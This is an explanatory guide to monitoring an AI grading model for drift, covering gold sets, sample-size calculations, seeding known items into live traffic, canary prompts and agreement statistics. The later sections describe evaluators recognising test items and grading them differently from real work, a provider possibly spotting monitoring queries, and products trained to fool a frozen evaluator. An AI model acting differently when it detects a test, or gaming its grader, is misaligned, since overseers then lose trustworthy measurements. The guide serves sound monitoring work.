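Easy items, which clearly deserve a pass or a fail, detect when an evaluator has broken down. A working evaluator almost never gets them wrong, so a few errors suggest a serious fault, such as instructions that were cut off halfway or a model that gives everything the same label. Easy items are nearly useless for detecting a small shift.

The Rasch model, a standard tool of educational testing, shows why. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) gives it as

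chance of a correct grade = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*θ* − *b*)),

where *θ* is the evaluator's ability and *b* is the item's difficulty. If *θ* drops by 0.5, an item that the evaluator used to grade correctly 98% of the time falls to 97%. One that it graded correctly half the time falls to 38%.

Drift in strictness also shows up mainly on borderline items. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) models an evaluator as having a threshold for each score, the level of quality at which it starts giving that score or a higher one. When the threshold for a pass rises slightly, verdicts are likely to change only on items close to it. The shop can find such items by looking for answers that two people grade differently, or that the evaluator itself grades differently between runs.

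Borderline items have drawbacks. Their verdicts flip by chance more often than those of other items, so the evaluator has to grade each one several times. People also disagree about the correct grade, so these items are better for detecting that an evaluator has changed than for judging whether the change is an improvement. A set full of them will also exaggerate how much the workload's pass rate has changed, much as specially constructed anchors overstated Gemma's shift.

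The set needs items across the whole scale to detect lost resolution. If every gold item deserved a 6, an evaluator that gave everything a 6 would look perfect. Even with a spread of items, one statistic may not be enough. When Zhang and Yang resampled their anchors, the gap between sound and flawed items flagged the collapsed Mistral only 51% of the time. The concentration of scores on a single value was a much clearer sign.

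Calibration also requires the evaluator's anchor scores to be spread out. The old Gemma's anchor scores fell within a two-point range, which was too narrow to determine the slope of a calibration line. The line that Zhang and Yang fitted to 24 anchors failed badly on the wider pool.

The shop can also write items whose grades it knows from the start. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) uses 210 constructed short answers, each with a checklist of ten elements that the answer contains or lacks by design. The shop could copy a good refund answer and delete the deadline, creating a matched pair that differs only in that fault. This method suits factual criteria better than tone or helpfulness, and it tests only the faults that someone thought to insert.

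### Settling the grades

Several qualified people should grade each item without seeing each other's grades or the evaluator's. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) asked annotators to choose between an original sentence and an edited one. It also hid which sentence was the original, what edit the researchers had requested, and which models had written and checked the edit. It randomised and recorded the order of the sentences so that a habit of choosing the first one would be visible.

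The plan for that study was two annotators, with a third to settle disagreements, but all three labelled everything. This made it possible to tell a consistent difference in interpretation from a careless slip. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* also argues against using a model to supply the labels. If the labelling model and the evaluator share a blind spot, the evaluator will score well exactly where both are wrong.

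Goldfarb and colleagues measure agreement between graders with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and aim for at least 0.67. On test items, two experts reached 0.83 on source type and 0.72 on neutrality, but only 0.65 on the direction of political lean. Agreement on whether a source was state-controlled fell from 0.93 on the first set to 0.69 on the test set. Few test items had state-controlled sources, so the 0.69 is uncertain, with a range of 0.52 to 0.83.

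When two experts disagree, a senior expert settles the grade. The team also looks for patterns in the disagreements, because repeated disagreement over one criterion often means that its definition is ambiguous and needs rewriting. Some disagreements remain because reasonable experts hold different views. Goldfarb and colleagues refer these to a larger group, which votes if it cannot agree. *ELBench* takes the median of three experts' scores and resolves disagreements in a consensus review.

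However the final grade is decided, the team should keep the individual grades alongside it. If the evaluator later fails an item that graders passed, a unanimous pass is stronger evidence of an evaluator error than a 2–1 pass. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that their single labels hide this kind of ambiguity and plan to record it in future.

### Wrong grades and items with two right ones

Agreement does not make a grade correct. If all the graders rely on the same outdated refund policy, they will agree on every item it affects and be wrong. Goldfarb and colleagues say that expert consensus is not objective truth, and that an equally qualified panel might have settled on different grades. AI evaluators can also agree more without becoming more accurate. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying a rubric without human labels increased evaluators' agreement with each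 other but not with people.

Other items have more than one correct grade. Suppose a chatbot states the refund policy correctly but curtly, and the rubric doesn't cover tone. A careful grader might consider both a pass and a fail reasonable. If the form allows only one choice, most people might choose fail while the evaluator gives a pass, and the shop would wrongly count that pass as an error.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, compared this forced choice with asking graders for every option they consider reasonable. They tested five commercial models as toxicity evaluators. When they used the usual forced-choice validation to select a model, it performed 34% worse than the one they selected after allowing for ambiguity.

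A simple remedy for items with two acceptable grades is to add an "either" option to the grading form. The team can leave items marked "either" out of its accuracy figure but keep them as anchor items, because the pass rate still changes when an evaluator switches from one acceptable grade to the other.

### More items or more graders

Each additional grader uses money that could pay for more items. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) studied this trade-off in *Forest vs Tree*. They fitted a simulator to five sets of human ratings on subjects such as toxic comments and chatbot safety, then used it to generate ratings for two models that differed in quality. For a range of budgets, they looked for the combination of item count and graders per item that best revealed the difference.

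The number of raters needed per item depends on the measure. When Pandita and colleagues measured accuracy against the majority label, the smallest sufficient budget on four of the five datasets was 250 to 2,500 ratings in total, with only one or two raters per item. They also measured total variation, which compares a model's answers with the full spread of human opinion. For that measure, the smallest sufficient budgets were 250 to 1,000 ratings, with 40 to 240 raters per item.

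Korn and Welty (2026) summarise the study in *Building better AI benchmarks* as showing that the customary three to five raters are often too few and that more than ten are often necessary. That advice fits total variation much better than accuracy. It is also hard to apply to a gold set, because on the toxicity data the best design for total variation spread 1,000 ratings over about eight items, too few to cover a shop's topics, let alone every grade within each topic.

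The best number of raters per item also depends on the number of possible grades. In simulations where one label was more common than the others, the best number for measuring accuracy was 1 with two labels, 4 with four, 10 with five and 80 with twelve. A pass-or-fail gold set therefore needs fewer raters per item than one with a five-point scale.

Pandita and colleagues got these figures from simulation and did not collect new ratings to check them. Results from other studies differ. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating more documents once each gave more stable rankings than rating half as many twice. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounted for each rater's habits across items, which raised the number of raters needed. On the chatbot-safety data, the best number of raters for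 one error measure rose from 40 to 100.

All of this work concerns comparisons between models, where one rater's mistakes largely average out. But a mistake in a gold set stays with its item and counts against the evaluator at every check. For pass-or-fail grading, two or three graders per item seems a sensible compromise, with the rest of the budget spent on more items.

### Freezing the set and recording the starting scores

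Once the grades are settled, the team freezes the items and grades together under a version number. Any later edit creates a new version. The team should run the same evaluator on both versions to connect the old series of results to the new one.

Goldfarb and colleagues aim to keep about 65% of their test prompts the same from one evaluation to the next and refresh the rest. They don't publish the prompts, because AI companies could tune their products to them. A similar division suits a gold set. The fixed part makes results comparable over time, but as *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) points out, it shows only that the evaluator is stable, not that the evaluator grades new kinds of output correctly. New items can test that, and they can replace items whose grades are out of date.

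Before monitoring begins, the evaluator grades the whole set, preferably several times. *Who Drifted* records the average gap between the evaluator's scores and the human labels as a baseline, then watches for changes in that gap. An evaluator that has always scored slightly higher than people do will therefore not set off an alarm. Most of the effect of a wrong gold grade also cancels out, because the same error is present in the baseline and in later checks. Repeated runs also show how often each verdict changes by chance, which affects how many items the set needs.

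### How many items are enough

Suppose the evaluator is right on 90% of items and the shop wants to notice a fall to 85%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. In a normal distribution, those requirements correspond to the values 1.645 and 0.842. If the shop tests a new set of independent items against the known figure of 90%, it needs

*n* = [(1.645 × √(0.90 × 0.10) + 0.842 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) / 0.05]²,

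or about 253 items. This treats the 90% as exact. If that figure came from another sample of the same size, each sample would need about 540 items.

Regrading the same items is more efficient, because differences in difficulty between two samples no longer matter. Only changed verdicts count. Suppose 6% of the verdicts change, with 5.5% going from right to wrong and 0.5% from wrong to right. Accuracy again falls by five points, and the shop now needs

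*n* = [(1.645 × √0.06 + 0.842 × √(0.06 − 0.05²)) / 0.05]²,

or about 147 items. It would expect about nine changed verdicts, eight of them for the worse. If changes in either direction were equally likely, at least eight of nine would be for the worse only 2% of the time. The formula is slightly optimistic with so few changes. An exact calculation gives 147 items about a 75% chance of detecting the fall.

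Random noise can eliminate this saving. If another 4% of verdicts flip by chance, half in each direction, the number of items needed rises to about 246. Errors in the gold grades also increase the number needed. If 5% of the grades are wrong at random, a drop in the evaluator's accuracy from 90% to 85% appears as a drop from 86% to 81.5%, and a test on new items would need about 398 items.

A deterministic evaluator always gives the same verdict on the same input, so one changed verdict proves that something in its model, instructions or settings has changed. If 6% of verdicts across the workload have changed, 27 randomly chosen items have about an 81% chance of including at least one. But the shop would usually see only one or two changes, far too few to tell whether accuracy fell or by how much, so it still needs the larger set for that. Few hosted models are deterministic, so the shop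 should also measure how often verdicts change when nothing else has before it treats a single changed verdict as proof.

Detecting subtle drift takes more evidence. *Who Drifted* tested a real model update that raised average scores by no more than 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 50 anchors and one regrading for every 20 items in the workload, the monitor detected the update in 7% of runs. With 200 anchors and one regrading for every five items, it detected the update in every run on general assistant responses and in 83% of runs on summaries. The number of anchors and the rate of regrading increased together, so the improvement can't be credited to the larger set alone.

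### Anchors in pairwise grading

In pairwise grading, "anchor" instead means a reference answer that the evaluator compares with all the others. Benchmarks such as Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval take every reference answer from a single model, which is also called the anchor. When comparing 22 models, this reduces the number of model pairings from 231 to 21 if the anchor is one of the 22.

Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues tried each of 22 models as the anchor on Arena-Hard's 750 prompts (*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, 2026). The strongest model, OpenAI's o3, was the worst choice. With DeepSeek-V3 as the evaluator, the ranking produced by anchoring on o3 had a Kendall's tau of 0.82 with the ranking from all pairings, compared with 0.96 for the middling Gemma 3 27B. On about 500 prompts o3 beat every other model, so those comparisons didn't show which of the others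 was better.

An unsuitable reference answer wastes comparisons, much as an easy gold item does. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate that a benchmark needs 617 comparisons that separate two models to show that one wins 55% of them. With o3 as the anchor, only 45% of comparisons separate the models, so the benchmark would need 1,372 prompts, almost twice as many as it contains.

The study examined rankings at a single point in time, not drift. But a team that grades its chatbot by pairwise comparison should keep the reference answers fixed, along with the rest of the gold set, because new reference answers can change the win rate even if the chatbot and the evaluator stay the same.

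## Placing known items in the evaluator's workload

A gold set is useful only when the evaluator grades it again, and it can reveal faults only in the steps its items pass through. In a live grading, software fills a prompt template with the rubric and the answer, a router sends the prompt to one of many servers, the model writes a verdict, and a parser extracts the grade from the text. Some systems also add context from earlier gradings. A fault at any of these steps can change the recorded grades even if the model is the same as before.

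A team can send known items to the evaluator as a separate batch at fixed times. It can also send them one at a time through a side channel, which uses the same model and instructions as the live work but makes its own calls. Or it can mix them into the live traffic, where they take the same route as ordinary answers.

| Fault | Scheduled batch | Side channel | Live seeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model version | Seen at the next run | Seen soon | Seen soon |
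| Edited prompt template | Seen if the batch loads the live template | Seen | Seen |
| Parser misreads verdicts | Seen only if the batch shares the parser | Seen only if the channel shares the parser | Seen |
| Router sends some requests to faulty servers | Mostly missed | Often missed | Seen if enough seeded items are affected |
| Accumulated context | Missed | Missed | Seen if seeded items land in long sessions |

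### Scheduled batches and side channels

The simplest arrangement is a batch. The evaluator grades the whole set on one day, once or several times, and the team compares each item's grade with the previous run. Sunkavalli recommends this routine for any evaluator that a company rents. A batch can miss faults that occur between runs. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a server misconfiguration that occasionally inserted stray text, such as Thai characters in an English reply, into the output of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It lasted from 25 to 28 August, so a batch on the first of each month would have missed it. A batch script that holds its own copy of the prompt template will also keep testing the old instructions after an engineer edits the live ones.

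*Who Drifted* uses a side channel. The current evaluator regrades one anchor in a separate call after every fifth, eighth or twentieth item in the workload, depending on the experiment. This shortens the delay, but it still tests only the parts that the side channel shares with the live route. Suppose a new model version writes "Result: pass" where the old one wrote "Verdict: pass", and the live parser records anything it can't read as a fail. If the side channel's parser accepted both wordings, the anchor grades would stay steady while the live pass rate fell sharply.

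Faults in the software around a model can be hard to find. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about a coding agent to three changes Anthropic had made: a lower default reasoning effort, an instruction to keep replies short, and a bug that discarded the agent's earlier reasoning on every turn after a session had been idle for an hour. The API was unaffected, so a monitor that called the model directly, with its own settings, would have missed all three. The length instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing before a broader set of evaluations showed a 3% drop on one of them.

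### Seeding in live traffic

Live seeding can reveal all the faults in the table, but only if they affect enough seeded items. In another incident from the 2025 postmortem, a router sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. The error affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. At the lower rate, a shop seeding 100 items a day would have had about one misrouted item a day, too few to notice. The routing was also "sticky", so follow-up requests tended to return to the same wrong server. A monitor that kept one session open might therefore have reached only healthy servers, or only faulty ones. The shop should spread its seeded items across sessions and hours of the day. As part of its response to the incidents, Anthropic decided to run its quality evaluations continuously on production systems.

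Placing anchor items also requires care with context left over from earlier work. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) examines evaluators that see the score an earlier evaluator gave before the answer was revised, and concludes that such scores compromise the independence of the new grade. An anchor item shown without an earlier score can't be used to detect this effect.

Some companies save money by putting many items in one prompt, which creates another difference between known items and ordinary ones. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) had five small open-weight models grade the same 2,000 items per task in random groups of 25. Regrouping the items changed 11–22% of decisions on two tasks, judging harmful comments and marking short student answers. Agreement with human labels barely changed. Even the majority verdict from fifteen random groupings differed from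 the verdict when the item was graded alone in 8–18% of cases. On star ratings for reviews, a much easier task, regrouping changed only 3–4% of decisions.

If the shop grades several live answers in one prompt, an anchor graded alone tests the evaluator on a different task. Putting the anchor in a prompt with live answers fixes that but adds noise, because the other answers differ each time. It may also change the verdicts on those answers. Xie and Alanwar recommend grading ambiguous items one per prompt.

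The number of criteria in each call can also affect scores. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) compares evaluators with a human annotator on 65 transcripts. An evaluator that scored forty qualities in one call rated the quality under study a point too low on average, on a 1-to-10 scale. The same model followed the human ratings more closely when it scored that quality alone. Teams should therefore score known items with the full live rubric, even if they want to check only one criterion.

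### How canary prompts are compared

The crudest canary check compares today's answer with a stored one, word for word. It raises false alarms because hosted models often give different answers to the same prompt. One reason is that the other requests a server is processing slightly alter its arithmetic.

A better check compares distributions of answers. Chauvin and colleagues, whose log-probability method found 37 suspected changes, collect responses to the letter "x" from two periods. For each token that appears, they average its log probability in each period and take the size of the difference, then average those differences over all the tokens. To test whether noise could explain the result, they pool the responses, repeatedly split them at random into two groups and redo the calculation. If only 3 in 1,000 random splits give a difference as large as the real one, noise is an unlikely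 explanation. They used a stricter rule for hourly tracking because they had no confirmed changes to calibrate against. They flagged a change only if the difference between two adjacent windows of 24 responses exceeded its recent average by at least 12 standard deviations and was also large in absolute terms.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) found that only 23% of the endpoints they reached through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, they therefore present a method that needs only the output text. It uses border inputs, which are prompts where the two likeliest first tokens are almost exactly tied. At temperature zero a model normally returns its likeliest token every time, but on a border input repeated calls return a mix of the two. A tiny change in the weights can break the tie, so that only one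 of the two tokens still appears.

To find border inputs, they send short prompts three times each and keep those that receive more than one answer. They store 50 responses to each of five border inputs, then compare three new responses per input with the stored ones at every check. Three responses are so few that an input with two equally likely tokens will return the same token all three times in a quarter of checks, even when nothing has changed. But the chance of this happening for all five inputs in the same check is (1/4)⁵, or about one in 1,000.

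The method checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these, showing that the provider had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different model with 14 billion. Hourly checks would have cost an average of 52 cents per endpoint per year.

A canary alarm is evidence of a change, but not of an error. On one endpoint in the log-probability study, the returned tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because the provider made a superficial change to how it divided text into tokens. The sensible response to an alarm is to run the gold set immediately. A canary as short as the letter "x" can't detect an edit to the shop's rubric, because it contains none of the rubric's text. To detect such an edit, the shop needs a second canary that includes the full instructions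 and an item on which the evaluator is nearly split between pass and fail.

### A seeding schedule for 10,000 gradings a day

Suppose the shop's evaluator grades 10,000 answers a day and the shop adds 100 known items a day, a rate of 1%. *Who Drifted* gives a price of $0.00156 per call to its stronger evaluator, so the known items would cost about 16 cents a day, compared with $15.60 for the ordinary work. Human grading costs more, because if three graders each spend two minutes per item on 200 items, the gold set takes 20 hours of work.

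*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb that the number of control questions should equal the square root of the number of labels a worker provides, which also gives 100 for 10,000 labels. But the rule is meant for estimating how good a worker is, and an evaluator that might change on any day needs a steady supply of control questions. Over a month of 300,000 gradings, the rule gives only about 550, or 18 a day.

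With a set of 200, each item comes up once every two days and about 180 times a year. The shop should shuffle the set and work through all of it before starting again. If it drew items at random each time, about six of the 200 would not appear in a typical week.

One pass through the gold set takes two days and gives 200 comparisons with earlier verdicts. By the sample sizes worked out for the gold set, detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85% takes about 147 comparisons if the evaluator is nearly deterministic, so one pass is enough. If another 4% of verdicts flip by chance, it takes about 246, which is more than one pass provides. A second pass averages out some of this noise but increases the delay to four days. These figures assume a single planned test, and a team that checks every day needs a stricter threshold to limit false alarms. Short faults are even harder to detect, since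 the evaluator will see only about four seeded items during a fault that lasts an hour.

Seeding items more often doesn't make up for having too few different ones. Suppose 20 of the 200 items concern refunds. The shop would need about 70 different refund items to detect a fall in accuracy on refunds from 90% to 80%. Grading the same 20 every hour would measure the evaluator's accuracy on those items very precisely but provide little information about its accuracy on other refund questions.

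*Who Drifted* measured how the rate affects the delay after a switch to a stricter prompt. With one anchor for every 20 items, the median delay was 830 items on general assistant responses and 640 on summaries. With one for every five, it fell to 430 and 202. The faster rate used more anchor gradings to reach an alarm, about 86 instead of 42 on assistant responses, so it bought speed at the price of extra calls. (The rate also affects whether the monitor blames the evaluator or the product.)

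### Taking seeded items out of the results

Seeded items must go through the whole live pipeline, but the team has to remove them before it reports any scores, because they are not among that week's answers and their mix of grades differs from the workload's.

Suppose the ordinary pass rate is 84% and half of the gold answers are acceptable. An evaluator that passes 95% of acceptable answers and 20% of unacceptable ones passes 57.5% of the gold set. Leaving 100 seeded items in a day's results lowers the reported rate to 83.7%. If the shop later raises the seeding rate to 5% to get alarms sooner, the reported rate drops to 82.7%, and someone may look for a fault in the chatbot.

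A failing verdict might also alert a supervisor, prompt an apology to a customer or send the answer into the next chatbot's training data. Each seeded item therefore needs a tag that is hidden from the evaluator and that the software checks after the parser records the grade. The shop can compare the number of items it seeded with the number it removed, since a mismatch means that some have leaked into the results or gone missing.

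### When the evaluator recognises a known item

All of this assumes that the evaluator grades known items the same way it grades any others. If it recognises them, its grades on them may not reflect its ordinary work. In the worst case, its grading of real answers drifts while its grades on known items stay steady.

Human graders provide the precedent. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) notes that crowd workers can identify gold questions collectively, which makes the questions ineffective as checks. Checco, Bates and Demartini (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, attribute this weakness to the small size of gold sets. Good gold questions are expensive, so platforms reuse them, and workers come to recognize them. Workers who knew which questions were probably gold didn't neglect the rest, and the overall quality of their work rose, so recognition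 doesn't always mean cheating. But they spent more time on the likely gold questions, so their time on gold questions no longer represented their time on others.

An item might be in an AI evaluator's training data. This is likely if the item comes from a public benchmark, or if the evaluator was trained on old logs that included the gold grades. A new version of the evaluator might then seem more accurate only because it has learned the answers.

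Repeated anchors may also be handled differently from new items. On the platform that Checco and colleagues studied, each worker saw a given gold question only once, whereas the shop's evaluator sees each item about 180 times a year. This repetition is harmless if every call starts afresh, but it matters if the evaluator keeps notes, works in long sessions or looks up similar past cases. Clearing that memory is one way to test for the effect. The same problem arises if the shop's system saves money by storing verdicts and reusing them for identical requests, because a repeated anchor will then get its old grade without reaching the model.

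An evaluator can also recognize a known item by its style. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked twelve models whether transcripts came from a test or from real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the newest model in each commercial family did best. Among real transcripts, the identity of the model that wrote them explained 11% of the variation in how test-like they seemed, mostly because of writing style. When a shop updates its chatbot, gold answers from the old version will soon be the only ones in the old style, so the evaluator may recognize them.

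The result is limited evidence about evaluators because Li and colleagues asked the models directly. They measured whether models can tell tests from real use, not whether they habitually do so while grading. Some known cues also don't help evaluators spot seeded items. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) compares prompts with rubric-style headings against plainer requests like those of real users, but an evaluator receives a rubric with every item, so the rubric can't distinguish the seeded ones.

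An operator can't reliably tell from an evaluator's rationales whether it noticed a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* that the internal activity of six open-weight models distinguished test prompts from ordinary conversation. Yet at least 94% of each model's responses to test prompts gave no sign of awareness, and the internal signal barely predicted which responses gave one. The test and ordinary prompts came from different datasets, so the signal may partly reflect subject or format. Even so, a rationale that doesn't mention a test is weak evidence that the evaluator didn't notice one.

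### Private items, rotation and matched pairs

The first safeguard is to keep the items private. The shop should never publish them, should exclude them from all training data, and should use a provider that agrees not to train on its requests. But a hosted evaluator receives the full text of an item each time it grades one, and the shop can't verify what happens to that text afterwards. Chauvin and colleagues add that a provider could identify monitoring queries and answer them consistently while changing its responses to other requests, although they think this would risk detectable inconsistencies elsewhere. Keeping the items private also doesn't address differences in style between them and the rest of the workload.

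Rotation limits how often the evaluator is given any one item. The shop might replace 50 of its 200 items each month, so that each item stays in use for four months and appears about 60 times. If accuracy falls on the whole set but holds on the 150 items carried over from the previous month, the new items are probably harder and the evaluator probably has not changed. New items should also resemble the chatbot's current answers, so that their style gives fewer clues that they are test items.

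Rotating items can hide slow drift, because each new item's baseline is the score the evaluator gives it on the day it is added. If the evaluator becomes slightly stricter every month, recent items will show only the latest part of the change, and after four months no item from the original set remains. A small reserve that the evaluator grades only twice a year gives a longer comparison. It also offers a rough test of recognition. An evaluator that does clearly better on heavily used items than on equally difficult reserve items may have learned the heavily used ones, though it is hard to confirm that the two groups are equally difficult.

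The matched-pair check looks for a difference directly. For each seeded item, the shop picks an ordinary answer from the same week that is similar in topic, length and apparent quality. People then grade both without knowing which was seeded or what the evaluator decided. These graders should not have worked on the gold set, because they may recognise its items. They need to grade the seeded answers afresh because the existing gold grades come from several people and a process for settling disputes. Checking the evaluator against those careful grades on seeded answers, but against a single quick label on ordinary ones, would make it look worse on ordinary work even if it did equally well on both.

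Suppose the evaluator agrees with these graders on 92% of 200 seeded answers and 84% of 200 ordinary ones. The 8-point gap has a margin of error of about 6 points, so agreement on the seeded items probably overstates how well the evaluator handles ordinary work. The evaluator may recognize the seeded items, or the ordinary answers may have been harder in some way the matching missed, such as an unusual policy or a muddled question. Even if the two figures had been equal, the same margin would have allowed a real gap of several points. Narrowing the margin to 3 points would take almost 900 pairs.

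## Comparing the evaluator with fresh human labels

If the grades on anchor items stay steady, the evaluator is grading old answers as it did before. It may still be wrong about recent answers from the live workload, which can differ from anything in the anchor set. Checking this requires fresh human labels, which are grades that people periodically give to those recent answers.

### An unchanged evaluator on new work

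An evaluator that hasn't changed can become less accurate when the work it grades changes. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained three open-weight models to pick the correct answer from a pair. The training answers came from older models that solved 17–26% of a set of olympiad-style maths problems. With each of three training methods, every evaluator did worse on answers from newer models that solved 42–50%.

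Part of that fall may be unavoidable, since a strong model's wrong answers can be harder to spot. But retraining the evaluators on the newer models' answers improved their accuracy on those answers, so the old training data also contributed to the fall. The evaluators also did worse on unfamiliar questions. These findings apply to evaluators trained for the job, and the accuracy of a general-purpose model with a rubric may change differently over time.

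The danger is greater when a company trains its product to score well with the evaluator. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) found that after such training, a frozen evaluator passed 89% of a product's wrong answers, up from 65%, while the product's true accuracy stayed about the same. Anchor items from before the training would have missed this change, because a frozen evaluator should grade them the same way as before.

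### Drawing and grading the sample

The shop should draw its sample at random from the log of recent gradings, so that it knows each answer's chance of selection. Customer complaints help it find faults, but it can't use them to estimate how common the faults are, because nobody knows how likely a bad answer is to produce a complaint.

The chances need not be equal. Suppose the evaluator grades 70,000 answers in a week and fails 9,800 of them. A simple random sample of 400 would contain about 56 of those fails. The shop could instead draw 200 from the fails and 200 from the 60,200 passes. Each sampled fail then represents 49 answers, and each sampled pass represents 301. If people reject 64 of the sampled fails and 1 of the sampled passes, the estimated number of unacceptable answers is

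64 × 49 + 1 × 301 = 3,437,

or 4.9% of the week's answers. Without the weights, the shop would count 65 rejections in 400 and report 16%.

This design measures the failure rate well but gives only a rough estimate of how many bad answers the evaluator misses. The evaluator catches an estimated 91% of bad answers here, but that estimate would have been 84% if people had rejected one more of the sampled answers it passed. A team most concerned about missed failures should use more of its labels on answers that passed.

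The graders should see the conversation, the policies and the rubric but, as with the gold set, not the evaluator's verdict. The shop should also mix the fails in with the passes, and have two people grade at least some of the answers so that it knows how often people disagree with each other.

Each batch should include some answers that an earlier panel graded, without labelling them as repeats. These linked items show whether human grading has changed, as trend scoring does in exams. Suppose people reject 5% of fresh answers in March and 8% in June. If the June panel grades the March items much as the March panel did, the fresh answers have probably got worse. If it also rejects more of the March items than the March panel did, some or all of the rise comes from stricter grading.

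### Agreement, kappa, sensitivity and specificity

Raw agreement is the share of answers on which the evaluator and the people give the same verdict. It is easy to understand but can be very misleading. If 5% of answers are unacceptable, an evaluator that passes everything agrees with people 95% of the time.

Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that two graders would reach by chance if each kept their overall pass rate but gave verdicts unrelated to the other's. If *A* is the raw agreement and *C* is the chance agreement, then

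kappa = (*A* − *C*) / (1 − *C*).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no more than chance. The evaluator that passes everything scores 0.

Sensitivity and specificity separate the two kinds of mistake. Here sensitivity is the share of unacceptable answers that the evaluator fails, and specificity is the share of acceptable answers that it passes. (Some papers count acceptable answers as the positives, which swaps the two names.) Consider an evaluator with both at 0.90, grading 1,000 answers from each of two workloads:

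| | Half the answers are bad | 5% of the answers are bad |
|---|---|---|
| Bad answers failed | 450 of 500 | 45 of 50 |
| Good answers failed | 50 of 500 | 95 of 950 |
| Failure rate reported | 50% | 14% |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 82.4% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| Fails that people would confirm | 90% | 32% |

The evaluator is the same in both columns. Kappa falls because, when nearly every answer is acceptable, two graders who mostly say "pass" often agree by chance. If a chatbot improved and its share of bad answers dropped from 20% to 5%, kappa would fall from 0.72 to 0.43, and a team watching kappa could wrongly conclude that the evaluator was deteriorating.

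Sensitivity and specificity are the better pair of measures for tracking an evaluator, but a random sample contains few bad answers from which to estimate sensitivity. With 400 answers, 5% of them bad, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points for specificity and 13 for sensitivity.

### Steady evaluators and Rwandan clinicians

A study of medical advice in Rwanda shows that an AI evaluator can be consistent and still be far from agreeing with experts. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, npj Digital Medicine, 2026) compared how five AI evaluators and six Rwandan clinicians rated about 3,000 answers to questions from community health workers. The answers came from AI models and other clinicians. The raters scored each answer from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, such as omitted information and likelihood of harm.

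When evaluators rated the same answers again, their agreement with their own earlier ratings averaged a weighted kappa of 0.90 (weighted kappa penalises large disagreements more heavily). Kappa between evaluators and clinicians averaged 0.22. Claude Opus 4.1, the individual evaluator closest to the clinicians, matched them on only 4 of the 11 criteria. GPT-5 was harsher than the clinicians on 8, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was more lenient on 8. A weighted jury of several evaluators matched the clinicians on 5.

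On one criterion, avoiding demographic bias, the evaluators' consistency did not show that they were accurate. They gave almost every answer a perfect score, while the clinicians found bias in some of the answers.

Answer length also affected the ratings. Each standard step up in length multiplied the odds of a higher rating by 1.2 for the clinicians and 3.4 for Gemini. If a chatbot update made answers longer, Gemini's ratings would probably rise more than the clinicians', even though Gemini itself hadn't changed.

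The clinicians are an imperfect standard. Their agreement with each other averaged only 0.32, even though pairs had discussed any scores more than a point apart. They also favoured answers written by fellow clinicians, more strongly than most of the evaluators favoured answers from their own model family. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that an evaluator might sometimes disagree with the clinicians because its score is more accurate. Their prompt was simple, with four examples, and a more detailed one might have narrowed the gap.

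How closely an evaluator agrees with experts depends heavily on the task, and a narrow task with explicit criteria gives them fewer ways to differ. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* describes an evaluator that sorted answers to surgical patients' questions into four categories, using the same framework as the physicians who reviewed the answers. It agreed with the physicians 93.1% of the time (kappa 0.85).

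The Rwandan clinicians received about $9.17 for each answer they graded, while the most expensive evaluator cost about $0.12. At the clinicians' rate, 400 labels would cost about $3,670. A shop can pay its support staff less than that, but no shop will label its whole workload, so it needs to get the most from a few hundred labels.

### Correcting the reported failure rate

If the shop knows its evaluator's sensitivity and specificity, it can work back from the failure rate that the evaluator reports to the true one:

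true failure rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The formula comes from epidemiology, where it corrects the results of imperfect screening tests. It inverts the pass-rate equation from the start of this subject, where *a* is the specificity and 1 − *b* is the sensitivity. For the evaluator in the table, which reports 14% on the second workload, it gives (0.14 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.80, or 5%.

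In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) add a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in both the evaluator's verdicts and the human labels. They tested it on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers, with GPT-4.1-mini as the evaluator. Uncorrected win rates were biased for all six models they studied. The corrected intervals contained the true rate in 95–99% of trials but were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

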